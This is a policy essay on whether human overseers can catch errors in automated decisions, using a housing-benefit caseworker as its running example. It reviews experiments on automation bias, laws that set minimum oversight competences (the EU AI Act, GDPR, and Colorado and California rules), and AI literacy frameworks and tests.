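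The researchers told the professionals using the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but these professionals followed it as readily as the other group followed the fair AI. Professionals who chose without AI somewhat favored women. Those using the fair AI did not show this preference, and those using the generic AI discriminated against women. The fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

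Automation bias is a poor explanation for this, because even when the AI gave one applicant a much better grade, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues instead describe *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to follow a machine's advice even when it is good. The AI still influenced the choices, as did the professionals' own preferences.

They also had a financial reason to ignore the warning. Their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant performed, and most would have earned more by always following the AI, whether fair or generic. In later interviews, professionals said they represented their employer's perspective and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The experiment had no trained group, so it can't show what a course on discrimination would have achieved. But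 the participants already knew the most important fact it could have taught them about the generic AI.

Money can also motivate people to check more carefully. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment in which people could consult an AI that was usually wrong. They answered 9 percent of questions correctly, compared with 27 percent for people without AI. Paying them raised this to 16 percent, which recovered less than half of the lost accuracy.

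A course on AI does not change the penalties for overriding a recommendation, which may matter more in an office than in a laboratory. According to the EDPS, operators may leave a recommendation alone because they fear the consequences if they override it and it later proves right. If the caseworker restarts a payment to someone who turns out to be committing fraud, his name is on the decision, but if he confirms a wrongful stop, his manager may never hear of it.

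The value of extra time is harder to assess. In Puppart and Aru's experiment, students who took longer to decide accepted fewer wrong recommendations, but also fewer correct ones. Extra time may only make people more doubtful, unless they can use it to look something up or phone the claimant.

None of these experiments varied people's workload or punished them for overriding, so they cannot show how much workload and fear of punishment contribute to poor oversight in practice. The agency could compare the effects of workload and training by halving the caseload of some randomly chosen caseworkers, sending others on a course, and planting the same known errors in everyone's files. If the smaller caseload helps caseworkers catch more of the errors and the course doesn't, they already had the competence but lacked the time.

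### Losing the skill

The agency may also be reducing the expertise it depends on. A caseworker who used to calculate every claim now mostly confirms flags, so he gets less practice at spotting figures that make no sense. New colleagues may never learn to calculate a claim. The very experienced radiologists who resisted false alarms had presumably spent years reading scans without automated suggestions. If nobody does that any more, there will be fewer radiologists with that experience.

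It is plausible that relying on AI weakens the skills overseers need, but the evidence is thin. AInauten's *Over-reliance on chatbots can diminish critical-thinking skills, study finds* summarizes an MIT study in which 67 people judged over four weeks whether news headlines and images were real. They were 21 percent more likely to be right with an AI's help, but by the fourth week their unaided performance on new images had fallen by 15.3 percent. Attributing that fall to the AI requires knowing how people who practiced without it would have done. Spotting manipulated images for a month is also very different from practicing a profession learned over years.

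The agency can guard against skill loss by having caseworkers decide some cases before they see the software's result. Closed cases would be better for this practice, because claimants with open cases could receive wrong decisions if caseworkers are less accurate without the software. The agency could also use the caseworkers' results over time to check whether their skill is declining.

### Does requiring oversight make things worse?

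In 2022 the policy scholar Ben Green argued that policies allowing governments to use algorithms for sensitive decisions, on the condition that a person oversees them, are flawed in a way that better training would not fix. Green held that people are unable to provide the oversight these policies require, so the condition doesn't protect the public. Worse, it can legitimize a flawed system, because an agency that could not defend the software on its merits can point to the caseworker who checks it, and can blame the caseworker when it fails. Green proposed that before adopting an algorithm, agencies should have to justify using one at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to democratic review.

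The claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is too strong as a general rule. False alarms did not sway the most experienced readers of brain scans, and The Parliament Magazine mentions child welfare experts in the UK who corrected an algorithm's erroneous advice. But Green's worry about legitimacy depends only on the weaker claim that agencies rely on overseers without knowing whether they succeed. Anyone who counts the caseworker as a safeguard without measuring how many wrong stops he catches is relying on him in this way.

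Some people reply that agencies should choose better overseers. The study by Jones and colleagues offers some support for this, since students with a high *need for cognition*, meaning they enjoy thinking hard, were the best at resisting the AI's persuasion. But a benefit office has to fill dozens of posts from the people who apply, and those who enjoy thinking hard may soon get bored of confirming flags.

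Better interfaces have had mixed results. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people saw AI advice in different formats, and the advice was right 75 percent of the time. Richer displays changed how often they followed the advice but did not help them tell good advice from bad. In one condition, participants followed 68 percent of the correct advice and overrode 44 percent of the wrong advice. In another, these figures were 77 and 35 percent. Overall, participants overrode correct advice in 20.8 percent of trials and wrong advice in 9.7 percent, so they would have done better to follow the advice every time. In an experiment on tutoring decisions, *AI Knows Best?* (2025) found that explaining the AI's reasoning in text made people more likely to accept its mistakes, while highlighting the relevant passages made no significant difference.

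The reply from institutions is more convincing, partly because they accept much of Green's argument. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) calls for a shift from individual oversight to a system that addresses both human and AI bias. The system would include rules on when to override the AI, continuous monitoring of outcomes, and data for decision-makers on their own performance. The caseworker would be one safeguard among several. An agency could still adopt all of this only on paper, so Green's demand for evidence would apply to the whole system as much as to the caseworker.

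There are also reasons to keep a human besides catching errors. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) argues that a person can be held accountable for a decision and can respond to someone's circumstances with empathy. In its example, a teacher talks to a student with poor marks, discovers an undiagnosed learning disability, and arranges more time and support. These are good reasons to employ someone with the time to talk to claimants and the authority to help them, but they do little to justify having a caseworker confirm 300 flags a day.

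### When the system is better than its overseer

An overseer may have to supervise software that is better at the task than he is. An early example is the 2024 trial of 50 doctors in Goh, Gallo and colleagues' *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, doctors who could consult a language model had a median score of 76 percent, compared with 74 percent for doctors with only conventional resources. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors gained almost nothing from consulting a model that was better at diagnosis than they were, and models have improved greatly since.

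The doctors would have scored higher on those cases if they had copied its answers. But an overseer can also have information that the software lacks. The caseworker may be worse than the software at estimating who has committed fraud and still be right to override it, because he phoned the claimant and learned about her back wages. He should give more weight to specific facts that the software didn't have than to a vague feeling that something is off.

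Overseers also need to consider more than accuracy. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the AI that used gender and nationality to assess borrowers was 91.7 percent accurate, compared with 84.5 percent for the fair version, so an overseer who always deferred to the more accurate system would have discriminated. The professionals could notice this without being better than the AI at predicting repayment, but they needed to know which grounds for a decision are unacceptable and be willing to act on that knowledge.

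The speed of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps by themselves, also makes them difficult to oversee. An agent might collect a claimant's records, calculate her entitlement, compare it with past payments, write to her and stop her benefit. If this takes 200 steps and each independently has a 99.5 percent chance of being right, only about 37 percent of claims would go through without an error (0.995^200 ≈ 0.37). A caseworker who spent 30 seconds on each step would need 100 minutes to check one claim. Gaube and colleagues add that the parts of such systems depend on each other, which can produce new kinds of failure.

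The caseworker therefore can't approve each step. He can review the claim just before the payment stops, when a mistake would start to hurt someone. The agency has to build a pause for that review into the process, and somebody has to know the work well enough to decide where to put it.

A second AI could also check the first. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial that comes close to this. Seventy-two doctors with AI training assessed six cases with optional ChatGPT recommendations, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a rating and a traffic light that summarized assessments from three other language models. This half scored 7.6 points higher than the doctors who saw only the recommendations (plausible range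 1.4 to 13.9).

This trial is the most direct evidence that a second AI can help an overseer, and the doctors needed no further training to benefit. The trial cannot separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure. It probably overstates the benefit, because the researchers planted the errors themselves and the other three models were unlikely to share them. In practice, models trained on similar data or given the same incomplete file can make the same mistake.

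Suppose the benefit software stops 1,000 payments and 50 of the stops are wrong, 20 of them because of back wages. The second AI uses the same monthly totals as the first, so it misses all 20. It flags 27 of the other 30, along with 73 correct stops. The caseworker then reads 100 files instead of 1,000, and more than a quarter of them contain an error, which makes his work faster and more rewarding. But if he reads only those files, he will never see the claimant's file.

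To find such errors, he has to check the 900 files in which the second AI found no problem, which contain 23 wrong stops. If he draws 100 at random, he has about a 93 percent chance of including at least one. He must then recognize it, which may mean phoning people, because the monthly totals alone will mislead him as they misled both systems. He needs less skill at checking ordinary files in bulk than before, but he still has to know the benefit rules, understand what information the second AI receives, and remember that a green light means only that it found nothing. If two of the sampled files involve back wages, he also needs the authority to suspend similar stops until someone has corrected the rule, since restarting only those two payments would leave the other 18 people without their money.

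## Minimum competences written into law

Several laws now set conditions on who may oversee or review an automated decision. Some require that person to be competent, so a benefit agency would break the law by giving the job to a caseworker who can't do it. Others exempt the agency from the rules on automated decisions if a competent person took part. The exemption gives the agency a reason to train its caseworker, but also a reason to exaggerate his role.

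### Overseers of high-risk systems

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, contains the most detailed duty. It concerns *high-risk* systems, including many that make or shape decisions about jobs, schooling and public benefits. The Act divides the work between the *provider*, which develops or markets a system, and the *deployer*, which uses it. Under Article 14(4), the provider must design the system so that an overseer can do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

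1. understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
2. stay aware of automation bias;
3. interpret the output correctly;
4. decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse an output;
5. intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

The first and third abilities require the caseworker to know that the software misreads back wages and to see the dates a claimant earned them. The fourth requires a working button that restarts a payment. The fifth is harder to apply to a benefit system, because somebody has to define a safe state. If the caseworker halts the software on the last day of the month, claimants are safe only if their payments still go out.

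The second item names a psychological tendency, automation bias, which is unusual for a law. But being aware of the bias does not ensure that people resist it. In the Pakistani trial, doctors could still be misled by bad advice after 20 hours of AI training. The list also leaves out motivation. A caseworker could have all five abilities and still confirm every flag because his manager counts closed cases.

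Article 26(2) requires the deployer, here the agency, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. An inspector can check authority in an afternoon by asking the caseworker to restart a payment and seeing whether he needs his manager's approval. Competence is harder to check because the Act doesn't define what is "necessary". If the caseworker recognizes one back-wage error in ten, the inspector can't determine from either article whether that is enough.

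The Act sets a minimum number of human checkers only for remote biometric identification systems, such as face recognition in a public square. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration and asylum. If each checker wrongly confirms 20 percent of false matches and their mistakes are independent, they will both confirm the same false match 4 percent of the time. But a lookalike may fool both checkers for the same reason, so the true figure could be much closer to 20 percent.

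None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), they now start on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and access to essential services, and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The European Commission had wanted the start to depend on whether technical standards were ready, but the Council and the Parliament insisted on fixed dates.

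Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a stand-alone system already on the market in December 2027 has to comply only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. If the benefit agency bought its software in 2025 and leaves it unchanged, the caseworker may have to wait until 2030 for the training and authority the Act requires.

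He may also never get them. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs, according to the amended text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*. Software that subtracts one income figure from another and flags any difference arguably infers nothing, in which case the Act would not apply, although the claimant's payment would still stop. This is a serious gap for welfare systems, because Robodebt also worked by matching records and doing arithmetic.

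### Protecting and training the overseer

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, covers companies that organize work through an app, such as delivery and ride-hailing services. Member states had until December 2, 2026 to write it into national law. Overseers under the directive also need competence, training and authority, including the authority to override automated decisions. Unlike the AI Act's oversight articles, the directive bars platforms from dismissing, disciplining or otherwise penalizing overseers for doing their job.

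This protection addresses the fear of overriding automated decisions, which no training course can remove. It probably works best against open punishment, because a manager who never promotes the person with the most overrides is much harder to catch.

Under the directive, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account. The platform must provide a contact person with the competence, training and authority to discuss and explain a decision, and must answer a request for review within two weeks. A driver can therefore ask that person what the software did instead of having to work it out from a letter.

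Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal departments, sets training requirements for four levels of systems, from those with minor and easily reversible effects to those with very serious and permanent ones. The first level requires no training. At the second, staff need documentation on how the system works. At the third, they must also complete training courses. At the fourth, the courses must be recurring, and the department must have a way to verify that staff have completed them. A human must make the final decision at the third and fourth levels.

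It makes sense to spend more on training when mistakes do more harm. But at the fourth level, the department verifies only that people took the course, so someone who attended every session and still can't recognize a wrong output meets the requirement.

### From a "sufficient level" to no specific level

Article 4 of the AI Act covers everyone who uses AI on an organization's behalf, which makes it much broader than the rules on high-risk systems. The original 2024 text required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, to their best extent, a "sufficient level of AI literacy" among these people. Article 4 has applied since February 2025, but its original text gave no criteria for judging whether a level was sufficient.

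In November 2025, the Commission proposed to drop the duty and instead have itself and the member states encourage organizations to promote AI literacy. According to Cuatrecasas, the Parliament rejected this in March 2026 and proposed a duty to "support" literacy, and the final law follows the Parliament's wording almost exactly. Since July 27, 2026, when Regulation 2026/1744 entered into force, organizations have had to take measures to support the development of their staff's AI literacy, but they do not have to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual".

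Suppose the benefit agency gives its staff a one-hour course and half of them fail the final quiz. Under the old text, an inspector could have argued that their literacy was insufficient and that the agency should do more, and the agency could have replied that it had done its best. Under the new text, the inspector's argument is much weaker because the agency has supported its staff and does not have to achieve a particular result.

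The agency must still consider what its staff already know, where they will use the system, and whom they will use it on, so giving everyone the same hour of training might not be enough. The Commission must publish examples of how to comply. A board of national representatives must recommend common objectives that take European competence frameworks into account.

This change may matter little to claimants, because short courses had mixed results in experiments and a required level of general AI literacy might not have helped them much. The sentence about individuals also refers only to the obligation in Article 4, so it shouldn't weaken Article 26(2), which requires the overseer of a high-risk system to have the necessary competence. But agencies might wrongly treat the general course as meeting this stricter duty too.

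The Act's definition of AI literacy includes the skills and knowledge of "affected persons" such as the claimant, but the duty in Article 4 covers only staff and others who act for the organization. The article includes her only as someone the agency should keep in mind when it trains its employees. She probably loses little by this, since a letter showing the two income figures would help her more than a course run by the agency that stopped her payment.

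Article 20 of the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, requires states to encourage and promote adequate digital literacy and digital skills in all parts of the population, and expert skills among those who deal with the risks of AI. A claimant would find this duty difficult to enforce because it only requires states to encourage and promote these skills.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives affected people a right to an explanation that they can use themselves. If a deployer bases a decision on the output of a listed high-risk system, and the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, the deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It isn't clear whether this right applies yet. The postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, while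 Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which suggests that it has applied since August 2, 2026. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in section 1 of Chapter III, so a deployer could argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027 and that deployers don't have to explain anything before then. A court or the Commission will have to settle this.

### When a human counts

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only *solely* automated decisions, so review by a competent person can take a decision outside it. In guidelines from 2017, the EU's data protection authorities stated that a reviewer who rubber-stamps every score does not have this effect (Rijo 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). Under the guidelines, the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

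The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 7, 2023, holding that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A woman who had been refused a bank loan asked SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay, how it had scored her. SCHUFA gave her only general information and argued that the banks made the decisions, while it merely supplied scores. If the Court had accepted this argument, the woman could have challenged only the bank's decision, and the bank couldn't explain the score.

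After *SCHUFA*, the test under Article 22 is how far the outcome depends on the score, so the presence of a bank employee is not enough to avoid the article. This is a better test, but it is difficult to apply. If the benefit software flags 1,000 claims and 20 of the flags are wrong, a perfect caseworker confirms 980 flags and one who never opens a file confirms all 1,000. A court that looked only at their confirmation rates, 98 and 100 percent, could hardly tell them apart. It would need to know which files they opened, how long they spent on them, and what they did with the wrong flags.

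The 2017 guidelines also treat Article 22 as a prohibition, not as a right that people have to invoke. Under this reading, an agency that breaks it is at fault even if nobody complains. If Article 22 is only a right, the claimant first has to find out that software made the decision and then object.

The Commission has tried to change this reading through the Digital Omnibus, which is separate from the law that amended the AI Act. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act* (2026) reported that the Council postponed a vote planned for June 29 because its members disagreed about the content. The Council and the Parliament have not yet agreed on a text, so the existing Article 22 remains in force.

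The United Kingdom has already loosened its rules on automated decisions. Since February 5, 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has allowed organizations to make significant decisions by software alone if they provide safeguards, unless the decision uses especially sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity. The safeguards include telling people about the decision and letting them contest it and obtain human intervention. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging this must consider how far profiling produced the result. Ministers can specify in regulations what counts as meaningful, so they can raise or lower the minimum without a new Act.

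California's regulations on automated decisions, which apply from January 1, 2027, cover businesses that use software to make significant decisions without human involvement. They define most precisely the human involvement that takes a decision outside such rules. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), a human counts as involved only if the reviewer understands what the output means and how to use it, examines it alongside other relevant information, and has the power to decide differently as a result.

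A caseworker who could only attach a comment to a flag would fail this test for lack of authority. A caseworker with full authority who read only the words "income mismatch" would also fail. If a business's reviewer fails, the business must notify people in advance and, with some exceptions, let them opt out or appeal to a human. The test doesn't measure whether the reviewer makes good decisions. The regulations also don't cover public benefits, so they wouldn't help a housing benefit claimant.

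### Colorado's attempt to define a real review

Colorado's law does cover public benefits, and it applies to organizations of every size. It replaces a 2024 law that never took effect, and it starts on the same day as California's regulations. Someone who receives an unfavorable decision can ask for a "meaningful human review", to the extent commercially reasonable. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, be trained for the review, consider primary evidence, and not default to the system's output. The reviewer also needs access to information about the system's inputs, limitations and main factors.

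The state's attorney general had to turn this into rules. An August 2026 draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), went into much more detail. Where feasible, the reviewer could be neither the original decision-maker nor that person's subordinate. Upper management could not steer the reviewer, and the organization had to protect the reviewer from retaliation. The more serious the decision, the better the reviewer had to understand its subject.

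The draft's training requirement was also more specific than a general course on AI. Reviewers had to learn about accurate and objective decision-making and the information the system considers, and to learn enough about the subject to recognize when more evidence would be valuable. An agency could test this last skill by giving a reviewer ten old files, some missing an important document, and checking whether the reviewer asks for the missing documents.

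Other parts of the draft would lower the competence the affected person needs. When an organization gave people their data, it would have to avoid unintelligible internal codes and explain enough for an average consumer to decide whether to seek a correction or review. If it had obtained a fact from someone else and had no documents to support it, the person's word that the fact was wrong would be enough. The organization would have to complete a review within 45 days and, where possible, suspend the decision in the meantime, so the claimant might receive her housing benefit while she waits.

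But the draft also made the kind of review depend on what the person wrote. In one example, a tenant loses her lease because her record of rule violations doesn't mention that investigations had cleared her of some of them. She explains this and sends proof, and the reviewer has to consider it. In another, a store refuses a shopper a credit card. The reviewer checks that the software worked properly, sees that the shopper's credit score is too low, and can stop there.

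If the housing benefit claimant wrote only "this is wrong", she might get the shopper's review, since the software worked as designed when it compared two figures and found a difference. To get the tenant's review, she would have to mention the back wages, so she would already need to know what went wrong. An agency could avoid this problem by asking everyone who requests a review whether they received any unusual payments.

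The August draft also barred automated decision-making technology from assisting in the review. This would have kept the reviewer from relying on one machine to check another, but it might also have ruled out useful help, such as the traffic-light display that improved doctors' diagnoses in the 2026 trial. The department revised the draft in October and adopted final rules on November 19, so the August provisions shouldn't be read as current law.

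Much of the dispute over the rules concerned how to prove that a human made a decision. The right to a review depends on whether the software "materially influenced" the outcome. In the October draft, the department presumed material influence if the decision-maker saw an output about the person and the decision agreed with it. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, objected that this confuses correlation with causation. It argued that the presumption would cover a trained reviewer who independently reached the same conclusion as the software, and would therefore penalize accuracy and discourage human review.

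Crenshaw is right that agreement proves little, as the two caseworkers with confirmation rates of 98 and 100 percent show. But a presumption only decides who has to produce the evidence. It seems fair to ask the organization for it, since the organization knows what its reviewer read and how long the review took, and the affected person has no way to find out.

Colorado kept a presumption in its final rules. It covers outputs, such as a score or recommendation about a person, that the organization reviewed before or during the decision, according to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026). To rebut it, an employer can show that the recruiter considered other material, had enough time to do so and was free to reject the output.

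### Which minimums can anyone test?

The table compares the main rules.

| Rule | Person covered | Competences named | Level set | Who checks | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 4 | Staff and others using AI for an organization | AI literacy | None for any individual | National authorities | February 2025, current text July 27, 2026 |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26(2) | Overseers of high-risk systems | Five abilities, plus competence, training and authority | "Necessary" | National authorities | December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 |
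| GDPR, Article 22 | Person involved in the decision | Authority and competence to change it (in guidelines) | More than a token review | Data protection authorities and courts | May 25, 2018 |
| Platform Work Directive | Overseers and contact persons | Competence, training and authority | "Necessary" | Data protection and labor authorities | December 2, 2026, through national law |
| UK 2025 Act | Person involved in the decision | None | "Meaningful" involvement | Data protection regulator | February 5, 2026 |
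| California regulations | Reviewers in businesses | Interpreting the output, analyzing information, authority | All three | State privacy agency and attorney general | January 1, 2027 |
| Colorado law | Reviewers of unfavorable decisions | Training, authority, use of evidence, access to system information | Must not default to the output | Attorney general | January 1, 2027 |
| Canadian directive | Staff using federal systems | Knowledge of how the system works | Training rises over four levels | Federal departments | 2020 |
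| Council of Europe convention | Whole population | Digital literacy and skills | "Adequate" | Conference of the convention's parties | Once a state is bound by it |

An outsider can fairly easily check some of these requirements, such as whether two people separately confirmed a biometric match or whether a platform answered within two weeks. It takes a little more effort to find out whether a reviewer had the power to change a decision and whether staff completed a course. But words such as "necessary", "adequate" and "meaningful" leave the organization to decide how much competence is enough, at least until a regulator or court disagrees.

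None of these rules specifies how many wrong decisions an overseer must catch or how many right ones they may overturn. The requirements that are easiest to test mostly concern what the organization provides. Testing them can show that an overseer has no chance of succeeding, for example because there is no override button, but not whether an overseer with a button, a certificate and a full file does more good than harm.

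### How much to leave to the deployer

There is a good argument for leaving the required level of competence unspecified. The benefit agency's caseworker, who catches 60 percent of wrong stops, reduces errors when the software is often wrong but adds to them when it is usually right. Under a law requiring every overseer to catch 60 percent of errors, he would qualify even where he adds errors. No single figure could suit a benefit office, a hospital and a bank, and any figure would go out of date when a provider updated its software.

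Businesses also object to the cost of detailed rules. Crenshaw complained that Colorado had published no quantitative estimate of compliance costs, and that the final rules would arrive shortly before they took effect. The Chamber asked for at least twelve months to prepare. It also argued that the October draft's rule on human review was more prescriptive than the law, which it said requires only a trained reviewer with the authority to override. That account is incomplete, because Holland & Knight's summary of the law also includes primary evidence, access to information about the system, and not defaulting to the system's output. The complaint about timing is stronger, because an employer can't design a review procedure, find reviewers and train them in six weeks.

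Another of the Chamber's requests shows a drawback of flexibility. It asked Colorado to confirm that tools applying fixed criteria set by people, such as eligibility cutoffs, fall outside the law because they exercise no discretion. That exclusion might well cover software that stops every payment where two income figures differ. The claimant would then lose her right to a review under this law because the software was too simple, even though a simple rule can be wrong about her as easily as a complicated model.

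Those who want stricter rules focus on the affected person. The privacy group EPIC and two other organizations pressed Colorado for stronger rules in October. Kerry Thornhill filed a comment the same month, summarized in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, that illustrates how a loosely worded duty fails. In the example, an employer tells a rejected applicant that it considered "employment information", when it actually rejected her because its records showed four months of relevant experience and it required twelve. She could use those two numbers to check the record or dispute the requirement, but the category alone gives her nothing to investigate.

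Thornhill also asked for records, made at the time, of what a human reviewer considered. These would help tell the two caseworkers apart, since only one of them opened the files. But records are easier to fake now that a language model can write a specific and sensible justification for a decision in seconds, whether or not anyone has thought about the case. A regulator would do better to compare the written reasons with the system's log of which documents the reviewer opened, and to reopen a few cases.

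The most serious objection to flexibility is that the organization judges its own overseers. Low standards save the benefit agency money, while claimants bear most of the harm. Even so, the law could require the agency to choose a standard, justify it and publish the results, rather than set the standard itself. For example, the agency might set a target for its caseworkers of catching at least half of all back-wage errors while overturning no more than 1 percent of correct stops, and then test them every year with planted errors. Claimants' groups could dispute the target, and a regulator could punish the agency for missing it or for setting it too low.

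Testing overseers would cost more than a course, and a small charity that uses one automated tool couldn't afford it. Colorado's August draft dealt with a similar problem by letting an organization's size and the cost of a review count against the right to one. But it presumed a review was reasonable if someone faced a severe and irreversible loss of a basic need such as housing. The organization could overcome that presumption only by showing that a review was technically or financially impossible or could not change the outcome. A duty to test overseers could similarly be lighter for small organizations, without exempting any whose software can cause people to lose their homes.

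## AI literacy frameworks, tests and pass marks

Under the AI Act, common objectives for AI literacy must draw on European competence frameworks, which are long lists of what people should know and be able to do with digital technology. A government that wanted to set a minimum for claimants or caseworkers would probably start from one of these frameworks, then look for a test and a pass mark.

### DigComp

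The EU's main list of digital competences is DigComp, which the European Commission first published in 2013. According to the Joint Research Centre (2025), the Commission's research service, at least 22 member states have adopted it and 27 certification schemes build on it. The current edition, *DigComp 3.0* (Cosgrove and Cachia, 2025), covers 21 competences, such as evaluating information and protecting personal data. It breaks them down into 523 learning outcomes, each describing something a person should know, be able to do or consider important.

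Every outcome has one of four levels. At the basic level, people carry out simple tasks, with guidance if they need it. At the intermediate level, they solve well-defined problems by themselves. At the advanced level, they handle complex tasks and guide others, and at the highest level, they find new solutions to specialized problems. The table lists the outcomes closest to what the housing benefit claimant and the caseworker need.

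| Need | Closest learning outcome | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Claimant recognizes an automated decision | Define "automated decision-making system" as a term in privacy statements | Intermediate |
| Claimant obtains reasons | Recognize that some systems work like a "black box", so their outputs are hard to explain | Intermediate |
| Claimant knows she has rights | Recognize that laws protect users of digital platforms and services | Basic |
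| Claimant challenges the result | Define how to exercise key rights in digital environments | Intermediate |
| Caseworker doubts an output | Recognize that AI output may be wrong even if it seems plausible, and that its user must check it | Intermediate |
| Caseworker overrides an output | Acknowledge the importance of human oversight when people develop and deploy AI | Advanced |

The claimant could achieve all four of her outcomes and still not get her money back. She might define an automated decision-making system correctly without realizing that one stopped her benefit. The outcome about black boxes might even discourage her from asking for reasons, although the agency could explain its mismatch in one sentence. The laws that protect "users" don't obviously include her, since the agency uses the software. She may also know how to exercise a right and never do it. DigComp includes exercising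 rights under digital law as a skill only at the advanced level, where it means helping other people exercise theirs. Its privacy outcomes mention having data removed but not corrected, and the loan applicant with the paid-off car loan needed a correction.

The caseworker does a little better, because he learns that a plausible output can be wrong and that checking it is his job. But no learning outcome covers overriding a system, and a general list couldn't include the fact that his software misreads back wages.

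Requiring everyone to reach a whole level would not solve this. The basic level allows for guidance, which suits a claimant with an adviser, but she could reach it without knowing what an automated decision is. The intermediate level includes that knowledge, but also writing simple programs and naming files consistently. In 2023, 44 percent of EU adults lacked basic digital skills by the EU's measure, though many of them could surely still spot a mistake in a list of their own wages.

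The omissions may partly reflect who helped write the list. The Joint Research Centre collected 2,488 learning outcomes from 16 existing initiatives, merged them with earlier DigComp material, and revised the result with experts. Of the 527 people who registered for its wider consultation in April 2025, 25 percent came from higher education and 18 percent from government bodies, and most of the rest worked in schools, training, business or the third sector. Seventy percent had used DigComp before. The breakdown has no category for people affected by automated decisions, though some of the third-sector organizations may have represented them.

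Cosgrove and Cachia describe DigComp as a starting point that users should adapt, so a ministry could add missing outcomes, such as "Find out which facts a decision about oneself relied on, and report any that are wrong." Austria has already added a whole area to its national version, covering basic access to digital technology and understanding of it.

### Frameworks for schools

The Commission and the OECD have also written an AI literacy framework for primary and secondary schools. International experts and CodeAI, formerly Code.org, supported the work, which produced a draft in May 2025 (Rowe, 2026). The Commission and the OECD invited feedback on the draft at online and in-person events, according to Media & Learning. In Germany, the education association Stifterverband coordinated a task force that collected comments from people in education, according to KI-Campus' *AI Literacy Framework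 published by OECD and the European Commission* (2026). The final version appeared on June 18, 2026.

The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform counts 22 competences in the Commission and OECD's AI Literacy Framework, all of which involve fairness, transparency and accountability. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission presents AI Literacy Framework with the OECD to prepare learners* lists its four domains as engaging with AI, creating with AI, managing AI and shaping AI. All four describe things a pupil does with AI, whereas the claimant is dealing with a decision that an agency used software to make about her.

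The draft, *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (OECD and European Commission, 2025), probably had no competence for obtaining reasons for a decision or appealing against one. DigComp has no outcome for either, and before publishing DigComp 3.0, the Joint Research Centre had an expert compare the two, who found that DigComp covered every competence in the draft. A teacher could still use the theme of accountability for a lesson on appeals. The final framework comes with classroom examples for primary and secondary schools (European Commission, *New AI Literacy Framework helps schools prepare learners*), but example lessons don't set the standard a pupil has to reach.

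UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, launched two AI competency frameworks in 2024, one for students and one for teachers. The student framework, by Miao and Shiohira, sets out 12 competencies, one for each combination of four dimensions (a human-centered mindset, ethics, AI techniques and system design) and three levels (understand, apply and create). The first dimension comes closest to contesting a decision. According to the New Zealand National Commission for UNESCO's *UNESCO AI competency Framework for Students and Teachers*, this dimension encourages students to "understand and assert their agency in relation to AI". That wording is broad enough that it could refer to objecting to a grade assigned by an algorithm or just to writing an essay without a chatbot.

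UNESCO's levels also progress towards building AI, which suits future engineers. But someone can be very good at designing AI systems and not know how to answer a letter from a benefit agency, so reaching a higher level does not mean having more of the competence a claimant needs.

### Self-ratings and tests

Researchers measure AI literacy mainly with self-rating scales and tests. On a self-rating scale, people indicate how far they agree with statements about themselves, such as "I can tell when an AI system is unreliable." Tests ask questions with right and wrong answers. Self-rating scales are cheaper to develop and much more common. Lintner's *A systematic review of AI literacy scales* (2024) found 13 self-rating scales and three tests.

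People are not very good at rating their own abilities. Zell and Krizan (2014) combined 22 earlier meta-analyses across many kinds of ability and found an average correlation of 0.29 between self-ratings and actual performance, where 1 would be perfect agreement. If AI literacy is similar and both measures follow a bell curve, someone who rates herself in the top half has about a 59 percent chance of scoring in the top half on a test, compared with 50 percent if self-ratings were unrelated to performance. DigComp lists accurately assessing one's own digital competence as an intermediate skill, which implies that people at the basic level can't yet be relied on to do it.

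Self-ratings give some information about confidence, which affects whether people object to a decision at all. But an agency that chose caseworkers by self-rating would select for confidence more than for skill.

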